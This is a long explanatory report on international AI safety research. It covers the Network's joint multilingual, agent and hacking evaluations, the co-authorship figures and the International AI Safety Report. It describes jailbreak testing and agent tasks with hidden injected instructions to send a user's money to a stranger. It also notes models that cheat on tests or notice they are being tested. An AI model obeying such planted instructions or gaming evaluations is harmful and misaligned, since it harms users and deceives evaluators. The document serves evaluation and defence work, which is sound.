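# AI safety research across national borders: obstacles, precedents and institutional designs

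## What cross-border AI safety research is and who does it

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems fail or do harm, and how to prevent it. Much of it happens inside a single country. Cross-border research involves people or institutions in at least two countries, and ranges from two professors writing a paper together to governments testing the same commercial model before its release.

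One such project came out in July 2025. Government bodies in Britain, the European Union and Australia gave the same two AI models the same hacking puzzles, 40 from the Cybench collection and 79 from Intercode. The three bodies started from identical settings, including ten attempts per puzzle, and then each varied different settings, one at a time, to see whether the scores changed (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). Staff in Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with the analysis. All of these bodies belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which published the findings to accompany its meeting in Vancouver (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025).

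The participants cared more about the method than the scores. *International joint testing exercise*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that they had learned from earlier joint exercises that small changes in how a test is set up can change the results a lot. A British score and an Australian score for the same model may therefore mean different things, so somebody has to check before comparing them.

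### Coordination and collaboration

People use "cooperation" for anything from a communiqué to a shared laboratory. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, divide it in two:

- **Coordination** means that several parties acknowledge shared views, or agree on common goals and then pursue them independently and in parallel.
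- **Collaboration** means that they pursue a shared goal jointly.

Cooperation includes both coordination and collaboration. An example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 countries and the EU reaffirmed a shared intent to steer AI towards good uses but set up no joint effort to act on it. The American and British AI safety institutes collaborated by jointly testing OpenAI's o1 model before its release.

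Bucknall and colleagues admit that scholars don't agree on these terms. The distinction is still useful because the two activities require participants to share very different amounts. A minister can sign a statement without disclosing anything, while a joint test usually involves sharing tools, methods or access to a model.

By this standard, the hacking exercise was collaboration. Some projects are harder to classify. In 2026 the Network completed its first guidance document for outside evaluators, described in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The members agreed the text, but each evaluator will apply it separately.

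### The research and the people who do it

Four kinds of safety research matter most here.

Evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can break into a computer or will help a fraudster.

Alignment researchers try to make a model do what its developers and users intend. Their best-known technique is to train the model on people's ratings of its answers. This can also make the model perform better, which is one reason it is hard to say exactly what counts as "safety research".

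Interpretability research looks inside a model, at the calculations between question and answer, to find out why it produces the outputs it does.

Verification checks whether a claim about a model or about compliance with an agreement is true. It is easy to confuse with evaluation. In an example from Bucknall and colleagues, finding out what data went into a model is assessment, while confirming or refuting a developer's claim that a particular dataset went into it is verification.

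Universities and public research institutes produce much of the published work. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, Carnegie Mellon University contributed to 646 English-language safety articles between 2019 and 2024, Tsinghua University in Beijing to 588, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences to 494.

Companies publish too (326 articles for Microsoft, 162 for China's Tencent), but they matter more because they own the most capable models, which outsiders often need permission to study closely. A company can also be a cross-border project itself. Bill Gates set up Microsoft Research Asia in 1998, and in 2015 one of its teams introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced machine learning. This shows that the benefits of a joint venture can spread widely, though the work was not safety research.

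AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The Network connects the institutes of Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. China isn't a member. In February 2025 it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to these institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

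Foundations and non-profit organisations fund research and bring people together. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation partly funded the work behind ETO's sorting of papers by topic. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) lists several channels between American and Chinese researchers, including a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua, which produced a bilingual glossary of AI terms, and the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists.

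A single project often spans several of these categories. The paper by Bucknall and colleagues has 22 authors from universities, think tanks and non-profits in Britain, the United States, Canada and France. None lists a Chinese institution, although the paper's main case is cooperation between the United States and China.

### Why work across borders

A system built in one country can do damage in another. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions that Australia said in 2026 that an agent (a model that uses software tools to take actions by itself) from the American company OpenAI had breached a government health data portal. Australia can't solve that problem by testing Australian models. The first reason Bucknall and colleagues give for why rivals may cooperate is that a technology creates risks no single actor can manage.

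Cost is another reason to work across borders, because research on the largest models takes a great deal of computing power, and few governments have both the computers and enough specialists. States have pooled money and skills for expensive science before, as the United States and Russia did on the International Space Station.

Pooling also cuts duplication. In the part of the 2025 exercise on fraud and leaks of private information, Singapore ran the main tests for everyone, while France and Kenya contributed tasks and other members checked the English results. Institutes that share a method can build on each other's findings instead of starting again. That only works if the results are comparable, so the institutes have to spend some of the time they save agreeing on how to test.

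The same exercise also tested models in English and eight other languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi, and native speakers validated the translations. Overall, models were only marginally safer in English, and for some models and risks the English results were worse than those in other languages. The sample was too small to show much about any one language, but the results suggest that testers can't infer a model's behaviour in Korean or Hindi from its English score. They need people who speak the language, and most institutes don't have speakers of all nine on staff.

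The most interesting argument for research between rivals is that it could help them trust the resulting technology. If American engineers built a device to certify how much computing power a data centre has used, Chinese officials would have good reason to wonder what else it does, and American officials would wonder the same about a Chinese device. If engineers from both countries design it together, starting at the lowest possible level of hardware and software, each government can ask its own engineers how it works. Bucknall and colleagues describe this benefit as plausible but don't claim that anyone has observed it with AI.

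Researchers and companies form many cross-border ties that governments didn't create, though governments can obstruct them. An academic may write with a colleague abroad because the colleague knows something useful, and a company may work with a foreign firm because it needs a supplier or wants its products to be compatible with the other firm's.

The case against joint work is that it can give a rival better AI or sensitive knowledge about weapons, computer networks and security. A hostile partner could also use its access to plant a hidden flaw in a shared system or misuse shared machines.

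### What the co-authorship figures show

The most useful figures on co-authorship come from ETO, which counts papers by their authors' institutions. A paper with authors at New York University and Oxford counts once for the US–UK pair. If someone at Peking University joins them, the paper counts once for each of the three country pairs, as ETO's *Cross-Border Tech Research Metrics* explains. Adding a second American university doesn't change the count. Nationality doesn't affect it either, so a paper by a Chinese citizen at Stanford and a colleague at Berkeley adds nothing to the US–China total.

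Deciding which papers count as safety research is harder. ETO trained a machine learning model to identify them using a very broad definition, and according to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, the model sometimes includes papers that don't belong. By that definition, about 45,000 safety articles appeared between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. This count does not include papers published only in Chinese.

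Bucknall and colleagues used ETO's data to see where the foreign co-authors of American safety researchers work. China overtook Britain as the largest partner in 2017 and kept that position through 2022. They left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete. They also found that most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

China's hold on first place may owe something to sheer volume. ETO's tables for 2019 to 2024 give this picture:

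| Country | Safety articles | Growth over the period |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% |

Researchers in a country that produces nearly three times as many safety papers as Britain would probably appear more often as co-authors even if no one preferred to work with them.

I wouldn't lean hard on the exact totals.

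American institutions produced 30% of safety articles from 2018 to 2023, according to ETO's earlier post, which would be about 13,500 articles. The newer table lists fewer, even though it covers 2019 to 2024 and the field is growing fast. ETO's data or sorting method probably changed.

There appears to be no published count of AI safety co-authorship for the years after 2022. Partial figures may be available from ETO. Its downloadable tables include AI safety as a field and flag incomplete years, and its *Country Activity Tracker*, the tool used for the 2017 finding, was last updated in December 2025.

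Figures for AI research as a whole are the nearest substitute. Researchers in the United States and China wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other two countries, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). More recently, WIRED magazine used an AI coding tool to go through the papers at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. It found US–China collaboration in 141 of 5,290 papers, compared with 134 of 4,497 in 2024, according to Ben's Bites' *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*. The share fell slightly, from 3.0% to 2.7%.

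The China Focus essay makes the bolder claim that American and Chinese cooperation on AI governance research intensified under the second Trump administration while official cooperation broke down. Its evidence includes dialogues and go-between organisations, which paper counts don't capture, so the NeurIPS figures can't refute the claim, though they don't support it much either.

### From Bletchley to the US–China talks

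Governments first discussed the subject together at the summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where the United States and China both signed a declaration on AI risks. In May 2024 ministers met in Seoul, and American and Chinese officials held a separate dialogue on AI in Geneva. That November the Network was formed, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. France hosted the next summit in February 2025, and in December the Network dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name. The second International AI Safety Report, the work of more than 100 experts, came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to launch a government dialogue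 on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September they added a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that both sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Such an exchange would be closer to coordination than to collaboration.

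## How national institutes test AI models together

Through the Network, the institutes of nine countries and the European Union translate test questions for one another, put them to the same models and compare the scores. They have published three joint exercises, which focused more on method than on scores.

### The Network and its new name

The Network began in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members signed a mission statement there and reviewed the results of a first joint test. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reported that the meeting also brought in more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content.

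A member doesn't need a large laboratory of its own to take part in joint testing. Australia drew on five outside groups for the second exercise, including the national science agency's data unit and an institute at the University of New South Wales, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

In December 2025, the Network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement", "evaluation" and "science". UK AISI, which coordinates the Network in 2026, describes this as a new focus on the science behind evaluation. A body with that mandate can tell a government how often a model helped with a fraud and how sure the testers are of the figure, without having to say whether the model is safe enough to sell. Ten governments would find it much harder to agree on that second question.

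The change was smaller in practice than it looks. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the founders had already presented the first test as a "proof-of-concept" for working out how to test internationally.

Members give different reasons for taking part. The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI aims to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and promises to advocate for US interests in the Network's discussions. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and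 Resources wants to identify and manage AI risks before they cause harm, and to make safety checks work for people who don't speak English. UK AISI talks mostly about trust and adoption.

These aims can coexist as long as the joint work stays technical, since an official who wants to counter authoritarian influence and one who wants to protect Kiswahili speakers both need to know how large the error in a score is. The two officials would disagree over whom to admit. It is hard to see how CAISI could reconcile its stated purpose with Chinese membership.

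### How a joint exercise runs

The clearest example of the procedure is the multilingual exercise of February 2025, which *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail.

The institutes first chose five risks to test: breaches of privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, violations of intellectual property, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety training). For each risk, they defined what counted as an acceptable answer. They then took 699 prompts from public collections, including 400 from the industry consortium MLCommons and 48 from a Japanese set called AnswerCarefully. They included some harmless prompts because a model that refuses everything isn't useful.

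The institutes then translated the prompts from English into nine languages, which produced more than 6,000 new prompts. Software did much of the first draft and native speakers checked it. The Canadian institute found that the software kept confusing Cantonese with Mandarin, so its staff had to rewrite a great deal by hand. Even a correctly translated prompt could fail as a test. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but it no longer tested anything because the copyright had expired in Canada and the Canadian annotators were judging answers by Canadian law.

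Singapore then ran the two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in all ten languages. It used Moonshot, an open-source toolkit that sends the prompts to a model, collects the answers and computes the scores. UK AISI has a similar program called Inspect, which the cybersecurity testers used in the July 2025 exercise. Shared software probably does more than a summit to make results comparable, because if two institutes each write their own code, a difference between their scores may come from the code.

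Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin with the same settings but on slightly different computing set-ups. That let the organisers check whether the scores depended on where the model was running.

A third language model first judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. The organisers chose a model unrelated to the two under test, in case the judge favoured models from its own family. Human annotators then labelled the same answers, and their labels took precedence wherever they differed from the judge's.

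In one example from Vij and colleagues, the judge and the human annotator disagreed. The prompt gave a man's name and address and asked whether a lock of his hair would work for a DNA test. The model explained what kind of hair a laboratory needs and advised the user to consult a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning. The human annotator rejected it because the detail would help somebody test a stranger's DNA.

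In the last step, each institute analysed its own languages with a guide and a metrics calculator from Singapore, and Singapore combined the results.

### The pilot of November 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise. They tested a single model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The American institute ran the multilingual one, which covered 14 languages, and the model did substantially better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, according to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

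This result concerns ability rather than safeguards. A model that answers fewer questions correctly in Yoruba may be less useful to a Yoruba speaker without being more willing to help a criminal. The pilot gave the Network a reason to look at differences between languages, and the next exercise tested safeguards directly.

### The multilingual exercise of February 2025

Averaged across the languages, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though Vij and colleagues found that the result for every language was within about 10 to 15% of the English one. The gap also appeared in Japanese and Mandarin, so it wasn't limited to languages with little training data.

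Results varied widely by type of harm. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest overall, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. The pattern was reversed on privacy, where English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and about 14% below for the other. Nobody seems to have expected this, and the exercise doesn't explain it.

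Some failures would be hard to find without a native speaker. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. One answer in Telugu about a man in Yokohama turned into nonsense about a film star. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid flat refusals, which would be impolite, so a program that looks for phrases like "I can't help with that" would miss many refusals.

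The judge model disagreed with human annotators on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15.0% and Mandarin at 10.6%. Jailbreaking caused the most disagreements in every language in which the institutes tested it, except English.

These figures are limited because the main results come from one run per language and most languages had few annotators. However, the organisers had repeated some tests beforehand and found the runs consistent enough. When a model received different verdicts in English and another language, the cause in over 80% of cases was a real difference between the answers rather than the annotator's taste.

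A separate strand of the same exercise dealt with hacking. The British institute led that strand and ran the evaluations. France supplied its own benchmark, and Japan and South Korea translated test material.

### The agent exercise of July 2025

The third exercise moved from chatbots to agents. Agents are harder to test because they act as well as answer, and a tester has to decide whether a whole chain of actions was safe. Seah and colleagues describe the exercise as the largest the members had run.

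In the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two models served as agents and two others as judges. Each agent received 156 tasks in each of nine languages, along with simulated tools such as a program for sending email. The tasks came in three kinds:

- The user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passes if it refuses.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file the agent has to read contains a hidden instruction, perhaps to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passes if it ignores the instruction.
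- The user makes a harmless request that is vague or risky, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contains a password. The agent passes if it leaves out the password or asks what to do.

The larger model, whose weights are private, passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller open-weight model averaged 23%. Both averages are much lower than the rates in the multilingual exercise, and Seah and colleagues take this as a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe.

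The figures include failures caused by incompetence as well as dangerous behaviour. An agent also failed if it tried to do a harmless but vague task and couldn't work the tools. Failures to carry out harmless tasks were common, at around 30% in English, so a pass rate of 23% doesn't mean that the model did something harmful in the other 77% of cases.

The same confusion can make a model look safer than it is. The smaller model did 8 percentage points better on information leaks in Farsi than in English. The Canadian annotators concluded from the transcripts that it was worse at following the hidden instructions in Farsi, not more careful. They expect the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

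English's slight overall advantage came from the larger model. The smaller one passed 35% of the French tasks and 24% of the English ones. No language was consistently safest across all kinds of task.

Translating tests for agents also caused problems that don't arise with chatbots. Each institute had to decide which parts of a tool's code to translate, and programmers in different countries have different habits. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool, the agent failed for a reason unrelated to safety. The Hindi version replaced M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile payment service, with an Indian one.

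#### Judges and humans

Seah and colleagues found that the better of the two judge models disagreed with human annotators on about 23% of tasks on average, and the weaker on about 28%. Disagreement ranged from 15% to 41% across languages and was usually highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Some of it was predictable, because the weaker judge's developer claims support for English only.

The judges were usually too lenient. For example, an agent might start on a malicious request and then stop to ask the user for a detail. Human annotators counted this as a failure because the agent had begun to comply, but a judge sometimes passed it because the harm wasn't complete. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than the humans.

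Human annotators are also an imperfect standard. They disagreed about whether an agent should send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. The organisers had also learned from the multilingual exercise to keep the judge's verdicts on a separate sheet so that they wouldn't sway the annotators.

The French institute tried to improve the judging. Under the original instructions, the judge had to identify the kind of task before grading the agent. The testers already knew the kind of task, so the institute wrote new instructions that skipped this step and had the judge check whether any tool had failed. It tried them in one full run as a proof of concept.

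#### Which test settings matter

The hacking strand was the most direct attempt to find out why two institutes might get different scores for the same model. The testers changed one setting at a time, then used a statistical model to estimate each setting's effect, accounting for differences in puzzle difficulty.

Most settings mattered little. Neither rewording the agent's instructions nor removing its tool for running Python programs had a significant effect. Without that tool, the agents ran Python through another one, although this took far more computation. Doubling the budget from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (pieces of text that the model reads or writes) produced almost no extra successes. Running each puzzle ten times instead of five didn't reduce the uncertainty much.

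The choice of puzzles affected the results most. In one set of runs, Model E solved 67.5% of the Intercode puzzles but only 10.5% of the Cybench puzzles, while Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. A headline about whether the model can hack would depend almost entirely on which collection the institute had used.

The one setting with a significant effect was temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Seah and colleagues attribute the drop in performance at high temperatures to Model E in their statistical analysis, but to Model F in their list of key findings. The detailed results fit Model E better. As its temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15 on Intercode, the number of different actions it tried rose by about 142% and its score fell by about 39%. In the fraud strand, South Korea varied an agent's temperature from 0 to 1 and found no significant difference in safety.

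Results also depend on how testers count successes. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts and failed them on others. An institute that reports the average success rate over ten attempts will therefore publish a much lower figure than one that counts any puzzle solved at least once, even from the same data. The second figure may be more relevant when the concern is a hacker who can keep trying.

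The tests also contained ordinary mistakes. One puzzle told the agent to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", and this error alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. A more capable model could probably have worked around many of these faults, but the published success rates may still be too low.

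I would not generalise from the finding that settings matter little, because that strand of testing covered two openly released models and had wide margins of error. Seah and colleagues warn that a larger token budget may help more capable models, and UK AISI has since published evidence that larger budgets raise success rates in hacking tests.

### Who designs the tests and who runs them

"Joint" can cover very different shares of the work. Adan and colleagues went through the published record of all three exercises and noted what each institute did in each one. That gave 29 records: ten institutes in three exercises, minus the United States in the third. (The Americans were not entirely absent from it, since the hacking strand used CAISI's version of Cybench.)

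The researchers separated two kinds of authority. Design authority belongs to whoever decides what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority belongs to whoever controls the computers, the money and the access to models. In simplified form, their records look like this:

| Institute | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
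| United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United States | Led and ran models | Commented on the hacking analysis | Did not take part |
| Japan | No role reported | Co-led and ran models | Translated and annotated |
| Australia | No role reported | Ran models | Ran models |
| France | No role reported | Supplied a hacking benchmark, annotated | Wrote tasks and ran models |
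| South Korea | No role reported | Translated and annotated | Ran models |
| EU AI Office | No role reported | Joined the discussions | Ran models |
| Canada | No role reported | Translated and annotated | Translated and annotated |
| Kenya | No role reported | Annotated | Wrote tasks, translated and annotated |

The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's role grew. In February 2025 its staff annotated the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis. In July they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which brought Kenyan risks into the test. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. There is no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise.

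The institutes shared credit for the tests more widely than control over them. Both later reports list four Kenyan staff as co-authors, and Canada's institute wrote the sections on Cantonese and Farsi. Adan and colleagues argue that getting credit for contributing to a test isn't the same as being able to run one. Nothing in the public record shows that Kenyan officials would have the access or the right to reuse the material if they wanted to repeat the July test on a new model next year.

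The table doesn't quite support an explanation based on rich and poor countries, because Canada is rich and has no record of running a model either. Canada and Kenya may both have preferred to work on languages, but Adan and colleagues admit that published documents can't settle whether they did. A blank in their records means only that no report mentions a role, and the pilot's report names only its three leaders.

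In the agent exercise, the judge models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The researchers also connect this with how little control the speakers of those languages had over the tools, though they concede that the records can't prove a cause. This suggestion looks weaker than their others because the February exercise's results were different. The worst language there was Japanese, although Japan was one of the leaders and ran its own tests, and Kiswahili was not among the six languages with more than 5% disagreement.

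Their proposals don't depend on that argument. They want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the exercise. Participants should also be free to publish separately and to keep using the tools they helped build. This would make the Network somewhat less efficient. Results are easier to compare when one institute runs everything on one platform, and comparable results were the purpose of the exercises. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on whether members want good joint reports or ten institutes that can each test a model alone.

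### Two institutes and an unreleased model

The United States and Britain have also tested models as a pair. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the two institutes' joint test of that model in late 2024. The institutes then tested OpenAI's o1, which the company released on 5 December 2024.

OpenAI gave US AISI and UK AISI access to o1 for a limited period before its release, according to their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The institutes' engineers and subject specialists evaluated what the model could do in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describes both institutes' methods and findings, with separate chapters on the British work on software.

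In this arrangement, unlike in the Network's exercises, the results mattered at least as much as the method, because a company was about to release the model. The tests also covered more sensitive subjects, and the testers needed the company's permission, whereas the first two Network exercises used models that anyone could download.

A pair of institutes can also avoid some of the problems that Adan and colleagues found. Each side brings its own tests and staff, so neither has to borrow the other's platform. But the two institutes must be roughly similar in strength, and most members of the Network don't have a partner like that. A company must also be willing to open an unreleased model to a foreign government, and getting it to do so for ten governments at once would be difficult.

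### The guidance of July 2026

After three exercises, the members tried to write down what they had learned. They discussed it in San Diego in December 2025 and published a list of agreed principles in February 2026. By their July meeting in Seoul, they had finished *Best Practice*, the guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It builds on NIST's draft guidelines.

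Much of the advice is standard experimental practice. Evaluators should decide why they are testing before they start, define exactly what they want to measure, keep complete logs and publish margins of error. They should also check an automatic judge against human labels on a representative sample. The disagreement figures from the exercises justify this check. Other parts of the advice are more specific to AI.

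The Network says that scoring should always be the same for every model, but that prompts and settings may differ depending on the question. If the evaluator wants to know the most that each model can do, giving every model the same prompt will understate what a model can do if it works badly with that prompt. This partly resolves the problem of the British and Australian scores, because two institutes may use different settings and still compare results, provided that both tried to get the best out of the model and graded the answers alike.

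During elicitation, an evaluator who keeps adjusting the prompt to raise the score may end up with a prompt that works only on those questions. The Network therefore recommends splitting the questions into three separate groups. The first, perhaps two to five questions, is for informal experimentation. The second, about 70 to 80% of the questions, is for tuning the prompts and settings. The evaluator doesn't look at the remaining 20 to 30% until the end, and reports only the score on those.

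The rule makes the final score less precise when the test set is small. Of the 156 tasks that each agent faced in one language in July 2025, it would leave between 31 and 47 for the final score, so a single task would move the result by two or three percentage points. However, the Network says that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more.

Evaluators should also check whether a model cheats, for example by searching the internet for the answers or finding a solution file left in the test environment. They should watch for signs that a model has noticed it is being tested, since it may behave differently in real use. In a mild case from the July exercise, an agent was asked to invent a false identity and use it to apply for a social security number. It did so, and remarked that such simulations should be used responsibly. Nobody yet has a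 reliable way to measure this awareness when the model doesn't mention it.

The guidance covers only automatically graded tests of what a model can do, using questions that someone else has already written. It leaves out agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how a model tends to behave, experiments on whether a model helps people carry out a task, and the interpretation of results. The members have therefore agreed least about the subjects they spent the most effort testing together, which were safeguards in ten languages and agents in nine. They plan to take up agents next.

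According to the February list, which UK AISI published, members and companies had not agreed on whether every test should rest on a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. They also had not agreed on how flexible a standard reporting form should be, or how to test a complete product as opposed to the model inside it.

According to UK AISI, three institutes have since each taken on one of the questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing complete systems. France's institute advised evaluators with little money to ask first what decision the result could change, and to start with light tests. Canada's institute argued for being as open as possible, except about sensitive details that could help an attacker.

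### What influenza laboratories share

Public health has a much older network of national laboratories. Since 1952 the World Health Organization (WHO) has run a system for tracking influenza. National centres collect samples from patients and send some of the viruses to a few specialised laboratories abroad. Scientists there study how the viruses are changing and recommend strains for the next vaccine. For at least the first half-century, manufacturers used the strains free of charge.

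In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu. More people had died of the virus there than in any other country. The government had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and it expected that Indonesians would be unable to afford the vaccine or would have to wait behind richer buyers. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, claimed that a country has sovereign rights over the viruses found on its territory. Critics replied that withholding samples endangered everybody, Indonesians included, because scientists couldn't tell whether the virus was becoming able to spread between people.

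In May 2011, after four years of negotiations, the WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which covers influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic but not seasonal ones. Countries agreed to share those viruses rapidly. In return, companies that use the system pay half of its running costs each year, a sum initially set at $28 million. A vaccine maker that receives samples must also sign a contract with the WHO and choose at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced, setting aside a share at an affordable price, or licensing its technology to producers in developing countries.

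The framework also dealt with scientific credit. Laboratories that receive a virus are supposed to involve scientists from the country it came from in the research and in writing it up.

Kenya's position is similar, because in both systems a country supplies something local while others own the equipment that turns it into a result. The influenza framework suggests that co-authorship doesn't satisfy contributors for long if the benefits go elsewhere, and that written terms can keep a network together after a quarrel. The AI exercises have no published equivalent of the WHO's contracts.

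But Indonesia had leverage that Kenya lacks, because nobody else could supply the viruses circulating in Indonesian patients. Any institute can hire Kiswahili speakers and write its own fraud tasks, and Kenya can't stop anyone from testing a model in Kiswahili. The irreplaceable part of AI testing is access to the model, which belongs to a company, usually in one of the richer countries. The developer is therefore more likely to be the party that can withdraw.

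The benefits of joint testing are also harder to divide than vaccine doses, which a government can count and ship. Model developers gain from joint tests (Vij and colleagues include a list of lessons for them), but a hint about weak safeguards in Telugu has no obvious price. The closest counterparts to a donated vaccine would be computing time or continued access to a model after the exercise ends.

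The influenza system's contracts apply to physical samples, but scientists can increasingly work from a virus's genetic sequence, which they can download. AI institutes would face the same difficulty from the start, because test questions, translations and annotations are already digital. Once the Network has published them, as it did with the multilingual prompts, contributors can no longer withhold them.

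## Joint scientific reports, research agendas and grants

Governments that won't give one another access to a model can still pool their researchers' knowledge by commissioning a joint summary of the evidence, agreeing on which problems need work, or funding grants together. Chinese researchers have taken part in some of this work, although their government is outside the Network.

### Who controls the International AI Safety Report

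At Bletchley, governments asked for a shared account of the science of advanced AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the work. He and his writers published the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The reports summarise existing research on what general-purpose models can do, what risks the models create and how to manage those risks. The writers don't run experiments and are not allowed to recommend policies.

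The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out rules that give the report's chair a great deal of power. He appoints the writers and their senior advisers, and he decides the scope and the final wording. Governments nominate one person each to an advisory panel, which meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. If the nominees can't agree on a passage, the chair settles it. A nominee who still objects to the near-final text can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix, but can't delete the passage. Britain wrote these rules for the first report, and its notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024, updated July 2025) refers to them again for the second.

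Many of the nominees are scientists. In the UK government's list of July 2025, Canada's nominee is its chief science adviser and Brazil's is a computer science professor at the University of São Paulo. Australia's nominee for the second report was a research director at its national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

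According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated an adviser for the 2026 edition. The British list of July 2025 had covered 30 nations. A government that nominates an adviser hasn't endorsed the findings, and the experts had full discretion over the content. People often describe these governments as "backing" the report, which overstates their support.

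The arrangement depends heavily on Britain. In January 2025 the UK government (2025) agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries found it a long-term international home. A year later the secretariat was still housed in UK AISI, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives it a wider scope than Bengio's report has. The panel covers AI's opportunities and effects as well as its risks, but not military uses. It must summarise existing research once a year without prescribing policy, and can add shorter briefs on single topics.

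The panel's 40 members serve as individuals for three years. The Secretary-General selects them after an open call and the General Assembly appoints them by vote, but governments do not vote on the text of the panel's reports. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and one of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country.

Even that much government involvement was disputed. The UN General Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine abstained, and its representative objected that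 the expert nominated by Russia managed a leading state-owned bank.

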